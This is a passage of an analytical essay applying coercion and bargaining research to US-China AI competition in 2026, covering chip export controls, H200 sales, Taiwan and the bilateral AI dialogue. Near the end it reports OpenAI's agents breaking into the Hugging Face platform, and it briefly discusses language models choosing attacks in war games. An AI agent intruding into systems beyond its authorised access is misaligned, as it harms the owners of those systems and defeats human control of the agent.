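Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) offers an explanation based on reputation. A target that gives in to one demand may invite another, so it has reason to resist, even when it expects to lose the war, to discourage later demands. The challenger can compensate the target by demanding less or by offering it something in return. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much compensation the target needs.

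His main example is Finland in 1939. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes Soviet negotiators trying for months to find out how much the Finns would concede, once pointing to places on a map and asking "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns refused to cooperate. Stalin had several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers, but he passed them up partly because he was confident that Finland would not dare to fight. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

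In the AI case, the compensation would be Aschenbrenner's promise to share the benefits of superintelligence. If Sechser is right, a leading country confident of its superiority would tend to offer too little.

The argument applies to a rival that still has some means of resisting later demands. China might refuse a first American demand to make Washington hesitate before making a second. But if the United States already had a decisive strategic advantage, a reputation for stubbornness would not protect China, because its next refusal would fail too. The reputational motive should therefore be strongest before the leader has secured its advantage, when an attack could also still help the rival.

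Stronger challengers may also fail more often because they ask for more. In Sechser's bargaining model, the challenger makes one demand and the target either accepts it or fights. A bigger demand gains more if the target accepts, but it also raises the risk of war because the challenger doesn't know how much the target is willing to suffer.

Suppose a challenger can make a small demand worth 30, which the target will certainly accept, or a large one worth 60, which leads to war if refused. A weak challenger has a 40 per cent chance of getting the large demand accepted and would lose 20 in a war. The large demand is worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 20 = 12 to it, so it makes the small one and always succeeds. A strong challenger has a 60 per cent chance with the large demand and would gain 30 from a war. The large demand is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 to it, so it takes the risk. Its threats succeed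 only 60 per cent of the time, less often than the weak challenger's, even though it is more likely to get a large demand accepted and is better off on average.

Sechser concludes from the same reasoning that threats should succeed more often against targets known to be determined, because challengers ask less of them. A rival that could show in advance that it would fight over the survival of its government, but not over limits on training runs, might receive milder terms. But it would have trouble proving this, since every target has reason to exaggerate its determination.

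Another explanation is selection, because Sechser could count only the threats that governments made, and governments don't choose at random when to make them. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes. In 60 of them the other side gives way as soon as it learns what the strong state wants, so no threat is made. The strong state makes threats in the remaining 40 and succeeds in 14, or 35 per cent. A weak state also has 100 disputes. Ten opponents give way at once, it threatens 20 that it expects to frighten and succeeds with 12, and it drops the other 70 disputes. The strong state has got its way 74 times and the weak one 22 times. A researcher who counted only threats would find a success rate of 35 per cent for the strong state and 60 per cent for the weak one, very close to the rates in Sechser's comparison of military spending.

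Some strong states don't want their threats to succeed. Austrian leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum of July 1914, because they wanted a justification for war. Sechser's list starts after that war, but he kept later threats that may also have been insincere, because the targets couldn't be sure at the time whether they were. Weak states have less use for such a pretext, so including these threats probably lowers strong states' success rate.

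The lesson for a leader depends on which of these explanations is right. If powerful states fail because they demand too much, the leader could improve its chances by asking for less. If they fail because governments that yield easily never have to be threatened, the figures are compatible with a world in which most governments quietly adjust to American AI superiority and only the most stubborn face threats. Even then, the leader should expect difficulty coercing any rival that had already held out against everything short of an ultimatum, probably including China.

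### Whether nuclear weapons help

Nuclear weapons have given a few states an enormous advantage in destructive power, so those states' record is one of the better guides to what a new military advantage might bring. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others, even when they had nuclear superiority over their opponents. They had found the same in earlier work after adjusting for possible selection effects, although no adjustment can fully account for disputes that ended before anyone recorded a threat.

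Only six of the 33 threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded. Two were Soviet threats, against France during the Suez crisis of 1956 and against Czechoslovakia in 1968. The other four were American, against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. According to Sechser, only the Suez threat could plausibly have raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons. The other five probably succeeded because of the challenger's conventional forces.

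A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva thinks results like these discredit the data. By the critic's reading of the statistical tables, threats succeed more often when the challenger has no nuclear weapons, when the target has them, and when the challenger is weaker in conventional forces. This would make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy", which the critic finds absurd. But Sechser's list could be accurate and still produce this pattern, since weak states may issue threats only when they have an unusually good chance of success. The objection is a better reason to be cautious about cause and effect than to throw out the cases.

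Other researchers have got different results by counting different events. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, whose 2009 study Sechser cites as evidence against his own finding, found that states with nuclear superiority win crises more often. A state can win a crisis without the other side fully meeting an explicit demand, so both findings may be correct.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. They argue that its success depends on whether the two sides had already taken nuclear capabilities into account when they entered the crisis. If they had not, those capabilities can still influence how the crisis ends, and a state that could inflict far more damage than its rival should benefit. The same may apply to AI. If the United States made a sudden advance during a dispute over Taiwan, China would have entered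 the dispute without allowing for it, so the new advantage could change China's mind in a way that a long-known one would not.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the poor record of nuclear threats by arguing that threats work best when the challenger could seize what it demands, or could punish the target with few consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things, and the consequences of using them are too severe for a government to make a credible threat over anything less than survival. The AI-designed drones and cyberattacks that Aschenbrenner expects might avoid both problems. A country that could disable a single data centre without killing anyone would have a far more usable threat than one with only nuclear weapons. The poor record of nuclear threats is therefore weaker evidence against AI-backed demands than it first appears, provided that the country making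 the demands could also prevent nuclear retaliation or keep its attacks small enough not to provoke it.

### Expected shifts of power

Sechser compares the strength of the two sides at the time of the threat. The commitment problem concerns how strong they expect to be later, which is harder to measure because nobody publishes those expectations. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations.

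One statistical study found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it. This is the clearest statistical support for the claim that rivals sometimes attack to stop a shift of power. But the finding concerns relative risk, and wars between any two particular states are so rare that even a doubled risk could still be low. If the yearly risk rose from 0.5 to 1 per cent, for example, the two states would still avoid war in 99 years out of 100.

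A forecasting model also captures only shifts that follow from past patterns, while the shift that worries writers on AI would come from a technology with no track record. Bell and Johnson's result shows that expected decline can be dangerous in general, but it can't show whether Beijing expects to decline. It also can't show whether a promise of good terms would offset the danger, because Bell and Johnson measured power, not offers.

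### Experiments on promises

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that the United States often fails to coerce much weaker countries, despite its unmatched armed forces. They cite a review of 15 prominent American attempts that found no complete successes. In their view, the targets believed the threats but doubted the accompanying promises. Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply in 2002 and 2003 if he expected Washington to remove him anyway. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States wouldn't press for regime change, but the United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011.

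In Sechser's *Goliath's Curse*, the target resists in the hope that a reputation for toughness will discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, in which the target expects more demands whatever it does and so gains nothing by conceding. This second motive doesn't depend on being able to resist later, so it would still apply to a rival facing a decisive strategic advantage.

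On this theory, greater power makes the challenger's threats more credible, because it would expect to win a war, but makes its promises less credible, because it could easily make further demands later. Cebul and colleagues don't claim to know which effect is larger in general. They expected a record of keeping bargains to make the challenger's promises more credible without weakening its threats.

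To test this, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Each respondent played an adviser to the American government in a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the story took this to mean provocations against American forces nearby.

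The researchers varied two details at random. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if refused, and how likely it was to keep challenging the American presence even if it got the islands. Finally, they chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

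| Average change in | If China was militarily superior | If China had kept its earlier bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Belief in the promise (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Respondents found a stronger China more frightening and less trustworthy, as the theory predicts. Fear had the larger effect, so on balance China's strength made them more willing to give in. China's good record with Vietnam made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist, and it raised belief in China's promise by nearly twice as much as military superiority lowered it. This record helped China about as much when it was strong as when it was weak.

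These effects are statistically clear but modest. Each of the two details accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in answers to any question, so respondents who read the same story still disagreed widely.

Cebul and colleagues note that their typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power had plenty of room to make the threat more convincing. When a target already takes a threat seriously, more power may do little to increase its fear while still reducing its trust in the coercer's promises. An AI leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case. Hardly anyone would doubt its ability to punish a refusal, and each further gain in strength would mostly make its promises harder to believe.

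### Whether broken promises are punished

A record of restraint can reassure a rival only if governments would lose something by ruining it. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested for such a loss in a survey experiment with 1,515 American adults, using a hypothetical scenario about military build-ups by China and Japan. When a country broke a commitment to peace, respondents were less inclined to believe its later commitments, especially if the country was a rival. They still wanted to cooperate with it on matters of common concern.

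The result supports the idea that a broken promise does lasting damage, but it also suggests that the damage might matter little to a dominant state. If other countries kept cooperating with the United States because they needed its AI, the United States could lose their trust and still keep most of the benefits of dealing with them.

A leader's own voters might also punish a broken promise. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In* (2015), ran a survey experiment on how Americans respond when a president breaks a promise to stay out of a foreign conflict. Cebul and colleagues cite it as evidence that breaking such a promise hurts presidents politically. This is compatible with Patell and Guest's doubts about promises to an adversary, because voters who object to joining a war abroad may care about American soldiers' lives rather than whether the president keeps a promise.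 If AI let the United States subdue a rival without American casualties, voters would no longer have that reason to object.

There is some contrary evidence from real crises. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis, draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every military mobilisation and verbal threat that American presidents have used for compellence since 1970. Its results cast doubt on the standard theories of costly signals, reputation and assurances. The thesis covers only one powerful country, and it has the same selection problem as Sechser's list because presidents choose when to threaten. Still, it is a reason not to assume that effects found in a questionnaire will appear in a real crisis.

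### How far the public can stand in for leaders

Cebul and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers reason differently from ordinary citizens. Earlier research found that experienced elites are more patient, think further ahead and are better at seeing a situation from an opponent's side. Judging a promise requires that kind of thinking, so the researchers argue that a survey of the public is a harder test of their theory. If people with no training notice that a strong China might make further demands, officials should notice it too. The researchers also found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers.

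This is a fair argument about the direction of the effects, which is all they claim. Survey respondents read a few paragraphs and lose nothing by refusing to concede, so the size of the effects could be quite different for real officials, who have intelligence reports, colleagues who disagree, and their careers or even their lives at risk.

The surveys' larger limitation is who answered and what they were asked. All three surveys questioned Americans. In Cebul and colleagues' scenario, respondents imagined their own powerful country losing some small islands administered by an ally. A Chinese leader facing a dictated AI settlement would be thinking about the survival of the Communist Party, and would have memories of American conduct that a paragraph in a questionnaire could not replace. The four answers available ranged from acceptance to refusal at all costs, so respondents could not choose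 to attack first.

### What war games can add

A war game lets players attack first, and it makes them argue with colleagues, work with incomplete information and deal with the consequences of what they did in the previous round. In a 2010s crisis simulation described in War on the Rocks, the Chinese team mistook the withdrawal of an American carrier for preparation to fight. A statistical dataset would have included the carrier's movement but not the misreading, and survey respondents would have been told what the movement meant.

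Testing whether an offer of terms provokes attacks would require two sets of war games. In both, the rival team would learn that its opponent was about to gain AI superiority, and in one set it would also learn what terms to expect. If rivals attacked more often in that set, the offer would be the likely cause, because the growth in power would be the same in both. Designers could also vary the terms, from a guarantee of noninterference to conditions on how the rival governs, to test whether their content matters as much as the bargaining model suggests.

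It is hard to run enough war games to measure how the offer changes the rate of attack. If the true rates were 20 per cent without the offer and 40 per cent with it, a designer would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and senior officials rarely have time for even one. A few games can reveal an option or a misunderstanding that nobody had considered, but not how likely it is. Players also know that the cities they lose are imaginary, and telling them that superiority is coming removes the doubt that might keep a real government from acting.

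Language models could play thousands of games, which would solve the problem of having too few games but not the others. They are trained on the same writings on strategy that researchers want to test, and small changes in their instructions can alter what they do. If a model playing China launched an attack, that would be evidence about the model, and perhaps about the risks of letting it advise a government, but not about what China's leaders would do with their own country at stake.

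### Whether power makes demands succeed

The statistics and the surveys seem to contradict each other. In Sechser's record, stronger challengers got their way less often, while in Cebul and colleagues' experiment, a stronger China got its way more often. The most likely reason is that every respondent in the experiment faced the same claim to the same islands, whereas real challengers choose what to demand and whom to threaten. Extra power probably helps a state obtain a given concession, but states then use that power to demand bigger concessions from more stubborn opponents.

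Sechser agrees more closely with Cebul and colleagues on why targets resist. Both attribute resistance at least partly to targets' fear of further demands, and this fear grows with the challenger's strength. The Chinese team's reaction to the American carrier fits that explanation, though a single exercise is little evidence for it. For a leader in AI, this makes the choice of terms more important than a further increase in its lead. It could use overwhelming superiority to ask for something limited that its rival could grant without becoming helpless, but states with that kind of advantage have more often asked for more.

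## What the United States and China are doing now

The case for an early attack assumes that the leader is pulling away and its rival has given up on catching up. In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI, but Chinese companies are fairly close behind in model quality and much further behind in the number of chips they have to run their models on. In November, the United States tightened its chip controls three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where AI safety was one of the subjects.

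### The size of the lead

Chinese models improved a good deal in the summer of 2026. Goel writes in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Moonshot's K3 model almost matched the most advanced American ones, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released models of similar ability.

Test scores from September suggest a wider gap. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (September 2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newest model a score of 58 on its index. In *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026), SiliconANGLE reported the Chinese company Xiaomi's claim that its own best model scored 46.3, compared with 44 for K3. Nobody can convert this roughly 12-point gap into months of lead, let alone military power.

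The risk of an attack depends more on what Chinese leaders believe about the AI gap than on its exact size. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes it can catch up has a reason to wait rather than attack.

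The gap in computing power is larger. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The American chips were also faster on average. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Harithas thinks these national totals can be misleading, because China only needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. It could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and perhaps clusters several times that size. But he expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and doubts that China could assemble that many from smuggled, weakened and Chinese-made ones. If he is right, China could stay in the race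 for several years and then drop out, and its leaders would know well in advance that this was coming.

### The American chips that Beijing turned away

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump made an exception for the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia. It is about six times as powerful as the best Nvidia chip previously allowed, but at least two generations behind Nvidia's newest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including security tests in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap at half the number sold to American customers.

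Little of this trade went through, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* and the accounts in Goel and Financial Express, which draw mostly on Reuters and the *Financial Times*.

| Date | What the American side allowed | What China accepted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Officials start reviewing applications case by case | Beijing agrees to import several hundred thousand chips |
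| May | Ten companies may buy up to 75,000 each | Buyers hold back after guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia delivers none |
| August | The limit is now reported as 100,000 each | ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 |
| November | Nvidia stops shipping | Several companies have about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 chips sit in Hong Kong |

Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips, including the H200 and related products, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even if all ten approved companies had each received 10,000 chips, the total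 would be only a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong.

Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and depend less on American technology. According to Engadget, Chinese officials also reportedly worry about hidden vulnerabilities in Nvidia chips, because the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. In August they let small batches in anyway, since most Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips.

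The US chip sales to China unintentionally tested an idea from the bargaining model, in which the leader lets the rival have enough computing power to make waiting worthwhile. Washington had commercial motives for the sales and withheld its best chips, so the test was hardly generous. Still, Japan was not refusing oil in 1941, and a government that thought it was about to lose everything for lack of chips would probably have taken 600,000 of them.

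The less comforting interpretation is that Beijing worries more about depending on American chips than about slowing its own AI development. If it suspects that the chips have hidden faults, sending more of them won't reassure it, and the United States loses one of the few ways to reassure China that don't rely on a promise.

### The end of rented chips

Chinese companies could get around American chip export controls by renting computing power abroad. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether renting out time on the chips counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to China.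 American officials now say these sales were illegal all along.

Since 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met, the United States has required a licence from anyone who knowingly supplies advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop Chinese users from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed.

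The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1 per cent of the 100,000-chip clusters in Harithas's paper. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. It also describes new checks on chip factories, which will need a licence to hand over advanced chips designed by companies that Washington hasn't approved.

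The rental market was probably worth far more to China than the H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, come to $9.6 billion a year, about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because the forecast includes lost sales to customers with no connection to China. Kress expects no loss, because other buyers are waiting for the chips.

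China's alternative is to make its own chips without the most advanced printing machines. In 2022 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, used older machines to make chips more advanced than experts had thought possible, by building up each pattern in several exposures. Harithas writes that the Chinese company Huawei reportedly has a prototype of a more advanced machine and hopes to use it for mass production in 2027. The bleak projection for Chinese chip-making by Saif Khan's think tank assumed that exports of chip-making tools would stop.

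China is therefore partly cut off, and more so since November. It can't buy the best chips and is losing the chance to rent them, but it makes some of its own and has turned down others. It has been catching up in models but not in computing power. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump has suggested that Nvidia's current Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Such a policy would keep China a few years behind rather than cut it off completely.

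### Whether the controls buy anything

Supporters of the controls think they secure the lead that any favourable settlement would depend on. Harithas describes the controls as half of a strategy in which the United States slows China down while building its own computing power as fast as it can. He focuses on winning the race and doesn't discuss what to negotiate afterwards.

In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), published in May as Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing, Mark Beall concludes that Trump's approach is working. Beall had recently met Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists in Beijing. He writes that they all complained about American policy in the same order, beginning with export controls and limits on rented computing, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk".

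The complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt, but weaker evidence that Beijing would concede much to have them lifted, since China can ask to discuss shared risks without conceding anything about its own AI projects. Beall also reports some evidence that it would not. When he remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One unnamed person's remark can't establish a government's view, but it suggests that at least one person close to Chinese policy associates this kind of cooperation with the collapse of the weaker party.

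The controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. In November it tightened a restriction that was second on China's list of complaints, and neither BIS nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the new rule as negotiable. Bessent's department had helped write the rule, and he was also the official explaining the AI talks with China.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to earlier research on preventing the misuse of AI. In its account, that research turned into a fear that China would reach human-level AI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Policymakers who can't specify the advantage they want to deny China will also find it hard to decide what to accept in exchange for sharing it.

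China's response so far has been economic. Its commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and promised countermeasures, without naming any. China could restrict exports of rare earths, which other countries depend on it for. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) lists rare earth supply among the disputes the summit left unsettled. A rival that can hurt the leader through trade has an option between waiting and fighting. The worked example left out this option, and Japan largely lacked it. The United States and China also kept their trade truce, which runs until January 2027.

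### What Beijing says, and what others say it thinks

In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). HeadTopics reports that he also wanted both sides to manage differences they couldn't yet resolve and to prevent escalation. It adds that the official Chinese summary of the meeting left out AI chips. In public, Chinese officials have said the controls harm China's sovereignty, security and development, and have treated AI itself as a shared danger. None of these statements describes American AI superiority as a threat to China's survival.

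Claims that Beijing fears domination come mostly from outsiders. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, the American writer Robert Wright suspects that China finds the chip restrictions "more deeply threatening than American policy makers realize". He bases this suspicion on how often governments have failed to see that their actions looked threatening to others.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese policy on human-level AI as a messy mixture. He says the goal is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He also doubts that reaching human-level AI first would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to find tasks where the technology worked and was worth its price.

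VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who says the People's Liberation Army has wanted AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) An army can want that for an ordinary war over Taiwan without thinking about superintelligence.

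Official silence is weak evidence that no sabotage is planned, since a government would be unlikely to announce it. But China's conduct is also consistent with having no such plan. It has rationed American chips to help its own industry, which makes sense if it expects a long competition. If it expected one side to win within two years, it would have more reason to take every chip it could get.

### Taiwan's chip factories

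Wright thinks the controls have made a war over Taiwan more likely. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips, and an invasion would probably put its factories out of action. China stood to lose from that while it could still get the chips. Once the United States cut China off, the loss would fall mainly on the United States and its allies, which gave China one less reason not to invade. Wright adds, following the logic of MAIM, that if the United States came close to human-level AI well ahead of China, disabling the factories might become a Chinese aim in itself.

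The first step is sound up to a point, but Wright overstated in 2025 how completely China had lost access. By Harithas's figures, 2.7 million of the 4.6 million AI chips China would have at the end of that year were American designs that Nvidia had modified to comply with the controls. TSMC also makes the H200, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Wright's description is more accurate now that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, though it stopped partly because Beijing limited imports. Washington had offered China limited renewed access to chips from Taiwan's factories, and China took up only a small part of the offer.

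It is unclear how much that stake ever deterred Beijing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing expects an invasion to leave it 30 worse off overall, of which 5 comes from losing Taiwanese chips. If it had no chips to lose, it would still be 25 worse off and would still not invade. But if it expected to be only 3 worse off overall, removing the same loss of 5 would leave it 2 better off, which would tip the balance towards war. So the controls matter most if Beijing is already close to attacking for other reasons, such as sovereignty. Xi and Trump discussed Taiwan in those terms in Shenzhen, where Xi urged Trump to do the right thing and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

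Wright's second step is weaker, because destroying the factories would leave the chips they had already made. Harithas's projections put the United States about 9.7 million chips ahead at the end of 2025, with Chinese factories making a little under a million a year. If American supply had stopped completely then, China would have needed about ten years to catch up at that rate. Chinese production could grow, and old chips lose value, so catching up might take considerably less time. But China would be fighting a war in the meantime, quite possibly against the United States. The attack makes more sense as a by-product of an invasion that Beijing wanted anyway, which is the more modest of Wright's two claims.

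His remedy is a serious dialogue in which the two countries agree on some rules. Selling China more chips could restore its stake in the factories, but the H200 episode suggests Beijing would refuse to depend on those chips.

### Preparing to stop China by force

In a paper published in August 2026, Stokes also recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI first, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China succeeds. His milder recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress in frontier AI.

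He was more specific at an online event a week later. According to the *South China Morning Post*, quoted by ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!*, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

Accounts of the proposal soon made it sound more definite. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the CNAS report suggested strikes and that people widely criticised the idea as reckless. The entry names no critics, and the report recommends an exercise. The blogger states his objection in his headline. Asking what evidence would justify an attack could also discourage one, if nobody could get that evidence.

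Harithas's paper contains a more practical objection, though he wasn't writing about Stokes. He expects China to hide large clusters of chips in places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, and to spread training across several sites. He thinks the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. If so, the intelligence that Stokes wants agencies to define could arrive too late to use, and American planners would not know which sites to target.

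The CNAS proposal shows that the stronger country can also find reasons to attack early, once it expects to lose its lead. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about states that hold a monopoly. CNAS does not speak for the American government, but Chinese officials who read about the proposal would have another reason to doubt an American promise to leave their AI projects alone.

### The talks

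Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. American and Chinese teams discussed AI again shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

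*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which nearly match but differ on the name of the talks and the timing of the next exchange. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by" November, while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in" November. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

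In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, and said the Shenzhen meeting would move the dialogue forward.

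The leaders discussed AI there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much more general.

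It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November. News coverage of the summit doesn't mention one, and the two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange.

The incident channel has the clearest practical use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computer systems in the other, much as OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on events that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

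A working channel would make it less likely that one country mistakes an accident for sabotage, but it would do nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. None of the announced topics covers what the United States would do with a decisive advantage if it gained one. A frightened rival would most need a promise about that, and Washington may see no reason to make one while China is still close behind.

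The two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a relationship of "strategic stability". They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. McGuire had suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.
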